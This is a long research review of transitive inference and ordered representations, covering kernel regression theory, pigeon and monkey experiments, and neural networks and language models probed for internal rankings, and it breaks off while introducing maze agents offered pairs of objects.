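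| Item | No exception, α = 0.2 | F beats D, α = 0.2 | F beats D, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.23 | 0.08 | −0.02 |
| D | 0.09 | −0.20 | −0.17 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| G | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.02 |
| H | −0.49 | −0.41 | −0.09 |
| I | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.36 |

Inside the loop, the ranks are reversed, with F above E and E above D. This lowers C and raises G. At α = 0.2, the exception reduces C's lead over G from 0.47 to 0.16, and at α = 0.5 the network wrongly ranks G above C, even though neither item was part of the exception.

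The backwards ranks are a compromise between two costs. The network looks for the cheapest way to fit the training pairs, where the cost is

[2/(1 − α)] × (sum of squared ranks) + (1/α) × (sum of squared pair memories)

If only the ranks were penalised, the solution with the smallest penalty would centre each ordered section on zero, so that C was low, G was high and the ranks climbed in between. Pair memory would then have to correct the ranks inside the loop. If only pair memory were penalised, the ranks inside the loop would be flat, which keeps those corrections small. A higher α penalises pair memory less and the ranks more, so all the ranks shrink, but the backwards slope becomes larger relative to the rest. The climb from D to F is about a fifth of the gap between A and I at α = 0.2, and nearly half of it at α = 0.5.

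For the nine-item list, the equations give a limit of α = 1/3, above which the network gets C against G wrong. Adding one item to each ordered section lowers the limit to about 0.17, just above the α of 0.15 for a simple ReLU network. Adding two items to the loop instead lowers it only to about 0.31. This agrees with Cheng and Lippl's finding that longer ordered sections make the task much harder, while a longer loop makes little difference.

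*A Mathematical Theory of Relational Generalization in the Face of Exceptions* (Cheng and Lippl, 2025), an earlier short version, gives a limit of 0.3 for seven items when E beats C. That figure probably comes from a stricter test. The equations give about 0.28 if B must also beat E, an item inside the loop. If the test counts only pairs whose items are on opposite sides of the loop, a list this short never fails.

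Developers often penalise large weights, both to stop a network from overfitting and to keep fine-tuning from overwriting what it has already learned. Here the penalty makes things worse by lowering the value of α at which the network gets C against G wrong. It also weakens pair memory, so the backwards ranks start to affect the trained pairs too. The network then gets the ordinary pairs D against E and E against F wrong, while still choosing F over D, the exception.

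### The same errors in language models

Cheng and Lippl then tested whether fine-tuned language models make these mistakes. They used four small open models with 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, two from Meta's Llama 3.2 series and two from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 series. The training questions asked whether one sports team would beat another, or whether one poker hand was likely to beat another. Some of the teams were fictional, and some of the poker orders reversed the true ranking. They repeated each test with 50 or 100 random sets of teams or hands. They also compared three ways of fine-tuning: changing all the weights (in the two smaller models only), adding a small set of new weights (LoRA), or changing only the final layer.

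On an ordinary nine-item series, the models mostly chose correctly on novel pairs, including inner ones. With sports teams, they showed both the distance and end-item effects, whether the researchers changed all the weights or only the final layer. With poker, the results were less regular, and when the researchers changed all the weights, the models did better towards one end of the order. Cheng and Lippl attribute this to the models' existing knowledge of poker. All but the smallest model also learned the true poker order better than the reversed one.

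With one exception, the models still generalised fairly reliably within each ordered section. They were inconsistent across the loop, where some scored below 50%. A model that had learned nothing useful about C and G would be right about half the time, so a score well below half suggests that the model had ranked them the wrong way round, as the kernel model does.

Three more detailed predictions also held up. The models did worse on D against E and on E against F than on the exception itself, and only those two trained pairs ever fell below chance. When the researchers changed only the final layer and increased the penalty on its changes, accuracy on C against G eventually fell below 50%, while accuracy on A against C fell but never dropped below 50%. Longer ordered sections also hurt performance more than a longer loop did. The theory doesn't explain two of the LoRA results, though. The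 size of the added set of weights didn't act like the penalty, and LoRA generally gave worse results than the other methods.

One exception can reverse an agent's preferences between items that the exception doesn't involve, which makes the agent's goals harder to infer. In the kernel model, an agent can wrongly choose G over C because the exception has distorted its single set of ranks. A preference for G over C therefore doesn't show that the agent has no overall ranking, or that someone rewarded it for choosing G.

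### What each effect rules out

A distance effect among inner novel pairs rules out pure pair memory, which would leave all of those pairs at chance. It also counts against simple step-by-step linking, which usually predicts the reverse. Von Fersen and colleagues made this argument against linking in 1991, but they admitted that the distance effect was "no special support" for value transfer, since several other theories predicted it.

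The end-item effect is even less decisive, and it doesn't particularly favour an internal ordering. On trained pairs, it counts against pure pair memory and linking, since neither explains why an animal should remember A against B better than B against C. But value transfer and the regression can both produce it. Supporters of a mental line can say that animals build the line from the ends inwards, but betasort, the best-known model of an internal ordering, has trouble reproducing the effect.

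The exact shape of the effect may be more useful. When von Fersen and colleagues extended their five-item series by one item at each end, the pigeons' accuracy on D against E went from the highest of the trained pairs to the lowest. Some decline is unsurprising, since neither D against E nor A against B was still at the end of the series, but the birds did better on A against B. The kernel model's ranks are symmetrical, so it should predict similar accuracy on those two pairs. Value transfer predicts the difference. A learning rule with larger updates after wins than after losses, like the one Ciranka and colleagues fitted to people, might predict it too, because it also crowds items together at one end. With only four pigeons, the result is a hint about how the birds learned their scores, and it doesn't show what the scores represent.

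The regression has the same ambiguity. Its scores are item values if the target of 1 stands for food, and positions if it stands for "comes earlier in the series". The equations are identical in both cases, so they predict the same choices for every pair. As long as the higher-ranked item in each training pair earns the same reward, more data on distance and end items can't show whether an animal has learned values or positions.

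## Experiments that separate reward value from order

To find out whether an animal chooses by reward or by order, an experimenter has to make the two favor different items. Some experimenters give the animal extra rewarded practice with a low-ranked item or a larger reward for choosing it. Others change an item's rank without changing its own rewards.

### Extra practice on the bottom pair

Training a pigeon only on D against E for hundreds of trials improves D's record of reward but leaves its rank unchanged. Olga Lazareva and Edward Wasserman did this with pigeons that had already learned a five-item series with equal practice on every pair. *Transitive inference in humans and rhesus macaques after massed training* (Jensen, Alkan and colleagues, 2017) reports that these birds still chose B over D as reliably as birds without the extra trials. Reward models given the same training either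 fell to chance on that pair or strongly preferred D.

Paxton points out a weakness in this method. Under standard learning rules, an item's value stops rising once it reaches the maximum the reward can support, and D may already be close to that limit after ordinary training. Lazareva and Wasserman tried to measure the values directly. On one measure, D's value appeared to have risen relative to B's in most birds, but another measure showed no consistent difference.

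Lazareva and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which some pigeons switched to preferring D after the extra practice, while others kept choosing B. According to Drake University, hippocampal damage in the same experiment impaired transitive choices only in birds that weren't relying on reward values.

This is good evidence that pigeons can reach the same answer in different ways, but it doesn't show that the two ways depend on separate parts of the brain. If the birds that ignored reward were doing something more demanding, damage to many other regions might also have hurt them more. A lesion that impaired only the birds relying on reward would be much stronger evidence for separate regions. The timing of the damage may also matter. Paxton cites limited evidence from other animals that hippocampal damage does a lot of harm before training but little after it, so the hippocampus may help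 to learn an order but not be needed to use it later.

Jensen and colleagues moved the extra practice to the start. Three monkeys and 33 students learned lists of seven pictures. Each student learned one list, and the monkeys learned a new one in every session, 130 in all. Each session began with 40 trials (20 for the students) of only the bottom pair, F and G. The second stage added the other adjacent pairs and every pair that included F or G, and the last stage used all 21 pairs. A learner that chooses by reward value should enter the second stage preferring F, which has been rewarded on nearly every choice, and should keep picking it over A to E until enough unrewarded choices lower its value.

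The students started out this way, choosing F about 80% of the time when it first appeared with a new picture, but by the fourth such trial their preference had reversed.

This brief bias is weak evidence for reward values because an internal ordering predicts it too. Someone who knows only that F beats G has reason to put F in the upper half of the list, but no reason to put an unfamiliar picture anywhere in particular. Betasort would place them the same way. The quick recovery doesn't settle the question either, because lowering F's value would correct the choice between F and all five new pictures at once. Jensen and colleagues reply that a reward rule that learned this fast would overreact to runs of good and bad luck, and that the students learned nothing else in the experiment at that speed.

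The monkeys tended to avoid F from the first trial that paired it with a new picture. When they first saw E beside F, for example, they chose E 60% of the time, although E had never earned them a reward. The rewards for E and F in that session can't explain this, but the monkeys had already learned many lists in which the opening pair turned out to be the bottom pair, and they had apparently come to expect it. Jensen and colleagues call this a "task representation". The monkeys therefore weren't relying only on each picture's own rewards, but they needn't have ranked the seven pictures, because a simple rule such as "choose the newer picture" would produce the same result.

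It's also unclear how much value F had gained. The monkeys' accuracy on F against G fell from 89% to 70% as soon as other pairs appeared, so they may have been partly repeating their previous answer in the opening block. Both species later chose correctly between pictures from A to E that they had never seen together, but F's value doesn't affect those choices. The pigeon experiment is the better test because its test pair included the item with the extra practice.

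### Measuring and changing what an item is worth

Paxton tested 12 rhesus monkeys in a series of experiments, which she published under the name Gazes in 2012, with Chee and Hampton as coauthors. She first asked whether ordinary training gives pictures values that could explain the monkeys' choices.

After the monkeys had learned a seven-picture list, Paxton showed them two pictures on a screen. Touching either one produced a food pellet at unpredictable times, on average every 30 seconds. Occasionally a picture from the list replaced one of the usual pictures for half a minute, during which touches produced no food. Paxton used the share of touches that went to the list picture as a measure of that picture's value. She checked the measure on a simpler task, in which monkeys learned which of two objects brought a reward and then had to learn the reverse. In that task, the measure rose and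 fell with the monkeys' choices.

Measured value didn't predict the monkeys' choices between pictures from the list. In six of the 15 test pairs, the lower-ranked picture had the higher measured value, yet the monkeys often chose the higher-ranked one. This is weak evidence against item values, because each monkey had only one measurement session with the list pictures, and a noisy measure could easily miss a real relationship. Even the correlation between accuracy and symbolic distance, which the ordering account predicts, was only borderline (*p* = 0.05).

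Paxton then gave the items different reward values. In one condition, a correct choice of A, B or C earned two pellets and a correct choice of D, E or F earned one. In the other condition, she swapped the amounts. The same 12 monkeys learned a new list in each condition, training until they chose correctly on more than 80% of trials with every adjacent pair. A monkey that follows the order should choose B over D in both conditions, while one that follows value should choose D when D earns two pellets. Choices on the test pairs earned no food, so the monkeys couldn't learn the answers during the test.

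When reward value and order conflicted, the monkeys tended to follow value. On the five inner pairs whose pictures differed in reward, they chose the higher-ranked picture 90% of the time when it earned the larger reward and 37% of the time, significantly below chance, when it earned the smaller one. They had mastered the adjacent pairs in both conditions, so a failure to learn the premises doesn't explain the result.

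Paxton suspects that the monkeys still knew the order and that value masked it. In the condition that favoured the wrong order, they chose correctly 76% of the time on two pairs whose pictures earned the same reward, A against C and D against F. She may be right, but A was correct every time it appeared in training, so reward history can explain a preference for A over C, and her figure averages that pair with D against F. She also describes the circumstances in which value overrides order as extreme, but a second pellet seems a fairly ordinary difference.

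Jensen and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion in 2019. They tested one group of four monkeys under two schedules of reward. In the reverse schedule, a correct choice of A earned one drop of water, B two, and so on up to six for F. The table shows what each picture then pays on average if a monkey chooses it equally often in each of its pairs:

| Picture | Drops when correct | Average, adjacent pairs only | Average, all pairs |
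|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 1.5 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| E | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 |
| F | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| G | never correct | 0 | 0 |

A monkey that chose by average reward would get four of the six adjacent pairs wrong, have no preference between A and B, and get only F against G right. Under the other schedule, A earned six drops and F one, so reward and order agreed. The monkeys learned six lists under each schedule. They trained on adjacent pairs for five to nine daily sessions, then saw all 21 pairs for two or three more.

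Q-learning, the standard reward rule, never got above 60% accuracy on the reverse schedule, whatever its settings, even after almost 2,000 trials with all the pairs. The monkeys did better, scoring above chance by the end of training and well above it during testing, although they learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than when reward and order agreed.

Reward value had some influence. In the first sessions, average rewards fitted the monkeys' pattern of errors about as well as an evenly spaced list did, or better. From the third session on, the evenly spaced list fitted better, but A, which earned only one drop, still did not fit its position in the list.

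A difference in feedback helps reconcile the two experiments. Jensen's monkeys kept earning water for correct answers during the test sessions, so they could learn that the picture with the smaller reward was the right one. Paxton's monkeys never got such feedback. When Jensen's monkeys saw each new inner pair for the first time on the reverse schedule, they were close to chance. That estimate is very uncertain because each monkey had only six first trials per pair, and a model fitted to the whole session puts them somewhat above chance. Reward value therefore seems to strongly influence a monkey's choice when it first sees a pair, but the monkey can learn to resist that influence when mistakes go unrewarded.

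The 60% limit also applies only to a learner that counts drops. A learner that counted every correct choice as 1, regardless of how much water it earned, would do well in the test sessions, because higher-ranked pictures are correct more often once all the pairs appear. The monkeys' success is therefore strong evidence that they weren't simply choosing the picture that had brought the most water, but weaker evidence against a single score for each picture based on how often it was correct. Jensen and colleagues conclude that a reward system and an ordering system work in parallel, but leave open what decides between them.

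### Joining two lists

An item's rank can also change while its rewards stay the same. In list linking, an animal learns two separate lists and then a single pair that joins them. Paxton's 12 monkeys had learned two seven-picture lists, A to G and H to N. She refreshed their memory of both and then taught them that G, the bottom of one list, beats H, the top of the other. They made 94 errors on average before they got this pair right more than 80% of the time.

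A monkey with an internal ordering can infer from that one fact that every picture in the first list ranks above every picture in the second. If the monkey has only a value for each picture, the fact seems to matter only for G and H. Pictures B and I were both second in their lists, so they should have similar values and the monkey should choose between them at chance. Picture F was sixth in its list and picture I was second, so the monkey should wrongly choose I. Monkeys do choose roughly this way between pictures from unlinked lists, preferring whichever stood higher in its own list.

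After Paxton linked the two lists, the monkeys were right 77% of the time when both pictures had held the same position in their original lists, and 59% when the correct one had held the lower position. Accuracy also rose with the distance between pictures in the joined list of 14, although response times showed no clear pattern. It didn't matter which list Paxton had placed on top.

Many researchers thought that item values could not produce this result. Lazareva and colleagues checked this with the Siemann–Delius model, the reward model they had also fitted to these monkeys' single lists. To their surprise, it predicted the monkeys' overall accuracy quite well on pairs with one item from each list.

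This happens because G, the correct choice in the linking pair, had never earned anything in its own list, so its value was already very low. To choose G over H, the model had to lower H's value even further, and many of the other pictures in the second list also ended up with values below those in the first. A learner with such values will usually choose correctly across the lists without having joined them into one order. The monkeys' training probably gave the values time to shift. After learning the linking pair, they practised all 13 trained pairs together until they got each one right more than 80% of the time. So "training on a single linking pair" somewhat understates what they did before the test.

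The values that produced this success left so little room at the bottom of the scale that the model couldn't keep the second list in order. In the fit for the monkey that Lazareva and colleagues use as their example, the values rise from H to N when they should fall. The model therefore did badly on new pairs from within the second list, where the monkeys still scored 67%. It also failed to reproduce the distance effect across the two lists. It predicted scores below chance on pairs such as B against L, where the correct picture had also ranked higher in its own list. These should be the easiest pairs for a learner with an ordered set of values in each list.

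List linking is evidence against these reward models mainly because of the pairs within the second list. An experimenter who tested only pairs across the lists, which seems the natural choice, could mistake compressed values for a joined order.

The monkeys' own order for the second list may not have been perfect either. Paxton found a distance effect within both lists after linking, but her analysis included the end items. When Lazareva and colleagues excluded the end items, the effect disappeared from the second list.

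The model had similar trouble with ordinary single lists. It predicted that accuracy on inner pairs would fall with distance, but the monkeys' accuracy rose. Lazareva and colleagues argue that the usual distance effect may therefore be a reasonable sign of an ordering. That goes too far, because Ferrera and colleagues showed that least-squares regression also produces a distance effect. The model that failed uses a particular kind of reward rule, which needs errors to separate the items' values. These monkeys made fewer errors because monkeys learn quickly and because they didn't have to repeat a trial until they got it right, as pigeons often do. This may partly explain why such rules fit pigeons better.

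### Networks that change their own connections

A learner that links lists as the ordering account proposes must be able to update what it has learned about items that aren't in front of it. Miconi and Kay, in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*, looked for a way a brain might do this. They trained neural networks to become good at learning lists, rather than designing a learning rule by hand, and then analyzed how the trained networks worked.

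Miconi and Kay's networks, with 200 units each, could change their own connections while they worked, whereas normally an outside algorithm makes all such changes. Every episode used a new list of four to nine random patterns. The network had 20 trials with adjacent pairs, followed by 10 with any pair, and then lost the changes it had made. After each of the 30,000 training episodes, an outside algorithm adjusted the network's permanent settings so that it would learn the next list better.

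Within an episode, the network changes its connections by a Hebbian rule, which links units that are active one after another. The change in a connection is roughly

*m* × (activity of the receiving unit) × (activity of the sending unit one step earlier)

where *m* is a signal that the network itself produces. When *m* is positive, the earlier pattern becomes more likely to evoke the later one. When *m* is negative, it becomes less likely. A trial has four steps: the network sees two items, chooses one, finds out whether it was right, and waits. Miconi and Kay wiped its activity between trials, so it could carry information forward only in its connections.

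The 30 trained networks appear to have settled on two different solutions. Networks with either solution did well on novel pairs from a single list, though the two with the less common solution were somewhat less accurate. An earlier version of the work, *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* (2023), describes how each solution works.

The less common solution is passive. When feedback arrives, *m* depends on whether the choice was right, so the network strengthens the connection between the items it just saw and the choice it made if that choice was right, and weakens it otherwise. The network updates only the two items on view. This is close to ordinary reward learning, and it is enough to choose correctly between B and D, but these networks fail at list linking.

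In the active solution, the network brings back items that aren't on view. Suppose it already knows that C beats D and E beats F, and now sees D and E together for the first time:

1. **Seeing the pair.** The two items enter with opposite signs, so the network in effect subtracts one from the other.
2. **Choosing.** The network picks an item. At the same time, it reactivates D and E in a different code, along with C and F, which it has previously seen paired with them.
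3. **Feedback.** It links D with E, whether or not it chose correctly, so that each will bring back the other on later trials. It also reactivates a pattern that represents the choice it made.
4. **Waiting.** Now *m* depends on whether the choice was right, and the network connects all the reactivated items to the choice pattern. If it wrongly chose E, then C and D move up the ranking and E and F move down.

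Miconi and Kay confirmed that earlier pairings matter by selecting episodes in which D and E were first paired on trial 20. C's position changed only if C had already been paired with D, and F's position changed only if F had already been paired with E.

In a test of list linking, an active network received ten trials with items A to D, ten with E to H, and four with D against E. It then chose correctly across the two lists, although it had never been trained to link lists. Like monkeys in an earlier experiment, it did poorly on the pairs next to the link, especially C against D. When a single trial of E against F replaced the linking trials, the network went by each item's position in its own list, so it scored far below chance on pairs such as C against E. The network still performed well after extra practice on one pair.

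Moving only the linked items and their neighbours is enough for lists this short, because every cross-list pair that the network would get wrong or leave undecided from position alone includes C, D, E or F. That isn't true of seven-item lists like Paxton's. In those lists, picture E was fifth in one and picture J was third in the other, and neither was next to a linked picture. The network would have to pass the change further along to get this pair right, perhaps over several trials as each item comes to evoke more of the others. Testing the network on longer lists would show whether it can.

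A network can link lists using a ranking with only one number per item. In the active network, this number is how strongly the item pushes the network towards a particular choice, and the network compares two items by subtraction. Its advantage over the passive network is that feedback about one pair also changes the numbers for absent items. Since the feedback only signalled right or wrong, the experiment doesn't show which item either network would choose if D gave twice as much reward as B.

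## What an ordering looks like inside trained networks

Miconi and Kay's two kinds of network behaved similarly on a single list but differently on a harder test. The researchers found out why by examining the networks' connections, which they couldn't do as thoroughly with a pigeon. Other researchers have since examined networks trained only on adjacent pairs, and have often found the items arranged in rank order inside them. This arrangement is evidence of an internal ordering only if the network relies on it and it isn't simply a record of reward.

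### Comparing two items across a delay

In *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another so that activity can continue after the input ends. Each network received one item, then no input for a while, then a second item, and had to choose the higher-ranked one, which required holding the first item in memory. The seven items were each a random pattern of 100 numbers, and training covered only pairs of items next to each other in the ranking, in both orders.

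The networks differed in what training could change. In some it could change every connection. In others the input connections stayed random, and training could change only the connections among the network's own 100 units. Kay and colleagues also varied how tightly they constrained the networks, through the strength of the connections at the start and the penalties on strong connections and high activity. They trained 200 networks of each type. All of them learned every training pair, but many failed on at least one novel pair. The table shows how many of each 200 got every novel pair right:

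| Constraints | Highest | High | Intermediate | Low | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All connections trainable | 200 | 200 | 198 | 192 | 162 |
| Input connections fixed | 200 | 181 | 165 | 110 | 65 |

In the bottom right cell, two-thirds of the networks had perfect training scores but didn't generalise fully. Simpler networks without feedback, which saw both items at once, never failed in 200 attempts, so the delay between items makes the task harder. Kay and colleagues then added noise to the successful recurrent networks until they made mistakes. These networks showed both the distance effect and the end-item effect without being trained to.

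The networks with trainable inputs and tight constraints compare items by subtraction. Suppose the codes for A to G are 3, 2, 1, 0, −1, −2 and −3 (the numbers are only for illustration). If B comes first and D second, the network works as follows:

1. **First item.** B pushes the network's activity to +2 along a line.
2. **Delay.** The activity rotates by about half a turn, which takes it to −2.
3. **Second item.** D pushes the activity by its own code, which is 0, so the total stays at −2.
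4. **Choice.** The total is the second code minus the first. It is negative, so the network chooses the first item.

If D comes first, the total is +2 and the network chooses the second item. Totals are larger for items further apart, which explains the distance effect. Kay and colleagues also simulated the rotation without the rest of the network, and it still separated trials where the first item was right from trials where the second was. The rotation would therefore be enough to do the comparison, though they didn't remove it from a working network to test whether the network needed it.

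Networks with fixed inputs can't learn to place items on a line as they arrive. Kay and colleagues measured how close the seven items came to a straight line, with 1 as a perfect score. At the start of the delay, the fixed-input networks scored 0.29 on average, about the same as random patterns. By the end, the score had risen to 0.73 in the most tightly constrained of these networks, so the line formed during the delay. In the least constrained, it reached only 0.39. In some networks of various types, the items formed a V.

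All of these networks got every novel pair right. A researcher who looked for a straight line too early, or in a network that used a bent line, could wrongly conclude that the network had no ordering.

### Which item order people answer faster

The solutions predict different response times when a pair includes an end item (A or G). In the subtracting networks, the code for an end item shrank during the delay, so the second item had more influence on the choice. These networks answered faster when the end item came second. The least constrained networks and those with fixed inputs usually strengthened the first item's code during the delay and answered faster when the end item came first.

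Kay and colleagues tested this on 392 people online, using seven fractal images and a one-second delay. Participants had 144 trials with adjacent pairs and then 252 with all pairs. They analyzed the 292 people who were above chance on the trained pairs by the end of training. These participants were right 60% of the time when they first saw the inner novel pairs, and they showed both classic effects.

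Of the 292 people, 189 (65%) were faster when the end item came first. The difference was statistically reliable for about half of those 189 individually, but for only 6% of the 103 who were slower. People therefore don't respond like the tightly constrained networks, even though those networks have the most intuitive solution.

This is good evidence against that class of network as a model of people. It is weaker evidence against subtraction, because adding the two items' codes along the output direction also gave the right pattern in the other networks, which mainly differed in how much weight each item got. A simpler explanation for people's speed is that someone who sees A first already knows the answer and can get ready to press the key, however the brain encodes A.

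### A stored order and a list of pairs

The small transformers Geerts and colleagues studied had two layers of eight attention heads and received both items together. Those that stored one fixed order in their weights showed the distance effect and the end-item effect. To see how these effects arose, the researchers recorded the final layer's activity for all 42 ordered pairs and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which activity varies most.

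The main direction accounted for about 41% of the variation. Pairs were ordered along it by signed distance, from G with A (−6) at one end to A with G (+6) at the other, with adjacent pairs near the middle. The second direction accounted for about 11% and seemed to reflect which item came second.

The final layer feeds straight into an output that training pushed towards +1 for one order and −1 for the other, so some direction in that layer has to separate the trained pairs. The informative result is that the untrained pairs also lined up in the correct order, arranged by distance. Positions along the line represent the results of comparisons rather than the items themselves, so they don't show how the network codes B or D alone.

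In the networks that had to use pairs listed in the input, the main direction accounted for about 73% of the variation, far more than in the networks with a stored order. But it mostly separated the pairs the networks had been asked about in training. Neither of the first two directions separated F with D from D with F, which need opposite answers, so a single dominant direction is not a sign of a ranking.

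These networks relied on the copying heads of the induction circuit described earlier. Geerts and colleagues tested this by switching off heads in the second layer. Removing any single head made little difference, except for a head that paid little attention to the matching label but seems to pass on information the others need. They then switched off all but that head and one other. The network did better the more strongly the other head attended to the right label, which is good evidence that the copying heads produce the answers.

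Pretraining on linear regression changed both the networks' scores and how they solved the task. The copying heads disappeared, and attention was spread over many positions. The main direction now accounted for about 72% of the variation and arranged pairs by distance, and both classic effects returned. Networks that had practised non-adjacent pairs from the list also chose correctly on inner novel pairs but showed no distance effect, so the absence of that effect doesn't rule out transitive inference.

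Geerts and colleagues intervened on the copying heads but not on the line of pairs, so their causal evidence about the choices is stronger for the networks that failed to generalise than for those that succeeded.

### A line that forms late and then fades

Singh examined the codes that one-layer transformers learned for individual items. Each code is a list of numbers (32 in the main experiments) that the network uses whenever that item appears. The networks learned hidden orders of 10, 15 or 20 items from adjacent pairs alone. In the 15-item network, the correlation between an item's position along the main direction and its rank was essentially zero before training and eventually reached 0.96.

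The network learned the trained pairs almost immediately, but the line took much longer to form. The line's straightness and the network's accuracy on novel pairs rose together later, then both declined as training continued. A network with a perfect training score might therefore not have formed a line yet, or might already be losing one. Singh measured the codes when accuracy on novel pairs peaked, so the 0.96 describes the network at its best. A developer who examined only the finished network might find a much less clear line.

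Singh also measured confidence, the gap between the network's outputs for the right and wrong answers. Confidence grew with distance even when the network no longer made mistakes. This makes confidence useful for testing capable agents, which may make too few errors for a distance effect to show up in accuracy.

The codes formed a line only when training penalised large weights, and Singh offers a proof of why. The proof assumes that the network compares items by one weighted sum of each code, and that the sums for neighbouring items must differ by at least a fixed margin. Any part of a code that doesn't affect the sum makes the code larger without helping the comparison, so the smallest possible codes lie on one line, in rank order and equally spaced.

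The trained networks' codes were stretched at the ends. Singh attributes this to end items having only one neighbour, which lets them drift outwards with little added penalty, but the proof already accounts for this and still gives equal spacing. With five items at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, moving the end items out to 2.5 and −2.5 raises the sum of squares from 10 to 14.5, so stretching doesn't minimise the penalty. A likelier reason is that the penalty competes with fitting the data. The same competition stretches the ends in the kernel theory's regression models.

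Singh then looked for similar lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model. The digits 0 to 9 lined up fairly well (a correlation of about 0.81, along the second direction), words for size moderately, and the months poorly (0.41). Singh takes the result for months as a sign that the model represents the calendar as a cycle. But Singh picked the best match among the first three directions, and with only twelve months, three random directions would produce a match that good nearly half the time, so the result can't distinguish a cycle from no order at all.

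The three directions were also nearly at right angles to one another, so the model has no general direction for "higher in the order". A probe fitted to sizes would miss an ordering of months or digits. If an agent ranks different kinds of things separately, a probe fitted to one kind could presumably miss its ranking of another.

Singh carried out no interventions and describes all of these results as correlational. The best causal evidence comes from Russin and colleagues' small networks, where erasing the rank direction made answers about the memorised order much less accurate.

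### Why a readable ranking may not be in use

A linear probe can find a ranking almost anywhere if there are few items and many dimensions. Given seven random patterns of 100 numbers, some weighted sum will almost certainly produce any seven values you choose. A probe could therefore read the ranks of A to G perfectly from the inputs to Kay's networks before any training. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, had this problem with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, where the probe fitted perfectly at every layer. Principal component analysis is safer because it doesn't use the ranks to choose the main direction. Another safeguard is to fit the probe on some items and test it on the rest.

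A second problem is that a network can contain the answer without using it, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show how the network chooses. Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked language models questions like whether 5.7 × 10² is larger than 580. Probes of seven open models identified the larger number more than 90% of the time, but the models themselves were right only 50% to 70% of the time. Mistral-7B was the extreme case. Its probe was right 96% of the time, but the model was right only 50% of the time because it almost always answered with whichever number came second.

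Researchers can test more directly whether a network uses information by changing its internal activity. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small networks to close nested brackets of many types in the right order. Probes could read how deeply nested each position was, with a correlation of 0.67 on the harder versions, but erasing the direction that encoded depth had no effect on accuracy. Cutting the single attention link from the closing position to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated brackets by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for cutting a random link.

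The network doesn't depend on the direction that the probe found. Further interventions suggested that its attention heads do use information about nesting to determine where they attend, so calling that information unused would be slightly too strong.

The effect of an intervention also depends on the layer. Cacioli asked language models to compare quantities such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight", and shifted their activity along a direction that tracked size. In the fifth layer of Llama-3-8B, the shift changed the probability of an answer by 2.8 percentage points on average, about four times as much as shifts in random directions. In layer 23, where the numbers were most clearly arranged by size, the shift had little more effect than a random one, so that arrangement apparently did not drive the comparison.

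I would not rely much on either figure alone, because the early effect is small and the late layers might use size in a way that a shift along one direction doesn't affect.

A failed probe is also weak evidence that a network has no ranking. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping in activity from another image changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes could recover the count well from the activity that represented the objects, but swapping that activity no longer changed the model's answer.

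A network can also have a common scale but decide mostly by other means. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models to compare pairs of lengths or weights, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m. Swapping activity that represented each quantity on a common scale changed the answers more reliably than chance, so the models had such a scale to some extent. But the researchers could control the answers better by swapping two separate comparisons, one between the numbers and one between the units. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the larger number has the smaller unit, so the two comparisons favor different answers. The models made most of their errors on close pairs with this conflict.

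### How much an intervention can show

Even a successful intervention doesn't establish that the network relies on a single line. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), which studies how language models represent whether an answer is correct, separates three tests that researchers often treat as interchangeable. Adding a direction to the network's activity shows that the direction can affect the output, and erasing it shows that the network needs it. Neither test shows how many dimensions the mechanism uses, because removing one direction can disable a mechanism that uses eight. To find that number, researchers have to swap subspaces of fixed dimension between inputs and identify the smallest one that carries the effect. In that study, five dimensions or fewer were enough.

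For a ranking, the equivalent would be to give D the position that A has along the line and leave the rest of D's code unchanged. If the network chooses by position alone, it should now choose D over B, C and every other item that A beats. If it chooses D over only some of them, something else about the items or pairs also affects its choices.

These results don't distinguish item value from an internal ordering. Kay, Geerts, Singh and their colleagues all weighted every correct answer equally in training, so, as with the regression, a line of values would look the same as a line of positions. In either case, moving D up the line would make the network choose it more often.

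Russin and colleagues accept that either simple association or a richer representation of relations could produce an ordered code. They think their own networks are probably closer to the richer representation, but say that a conclusive test may need items that differ in two or more ways. For example, if a network learned to order the same items by both price and weight, one value per item couldn't hold both orders. Two separate values could, so the test would also need questions that combine them, such as which of two items is more like a third overall.

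Unequal rewards offer a more direct test. An experimenter could train a network by reinforcement, keeping B above D in the order but giving several times as much reward for correct choices of D. Jensen and colleagues did this with monkeys, using drops of water. If the network's line represents value, D should then move above B, but if it represents position, D should stay below. The network might have both lines, in different directions, and erasing each in turn would show which one its choices depended on.

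## Do an agent's goals and preferences form one ranking?

The networks in these experiments learned an order that an experimenter had chosen. Researchers who study agents' goals and preferences usually take an already trained agent instead, offer it many pairs of options and check whether one number per option can account for its choices. These tests show how consistent the agent's choices are. They don't show how it combines separate comparisons, because it hasn't first learned a chain of adjacent pairs, as an animal does in the five-item task.

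### Maze agents offered two objects

The maze agents mentioned at the beginning come from Jason Brown and Edward Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Twelve agents trained on a single goal object, and another 96 trained on one object and then a second. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used four colours and six shapes, including one colour and two shapes that no goal had ever had. That made 24 objects and 276 pairs, with 100 mazes for each pair. A run ended after 200 steps if the agent had reached neither object.

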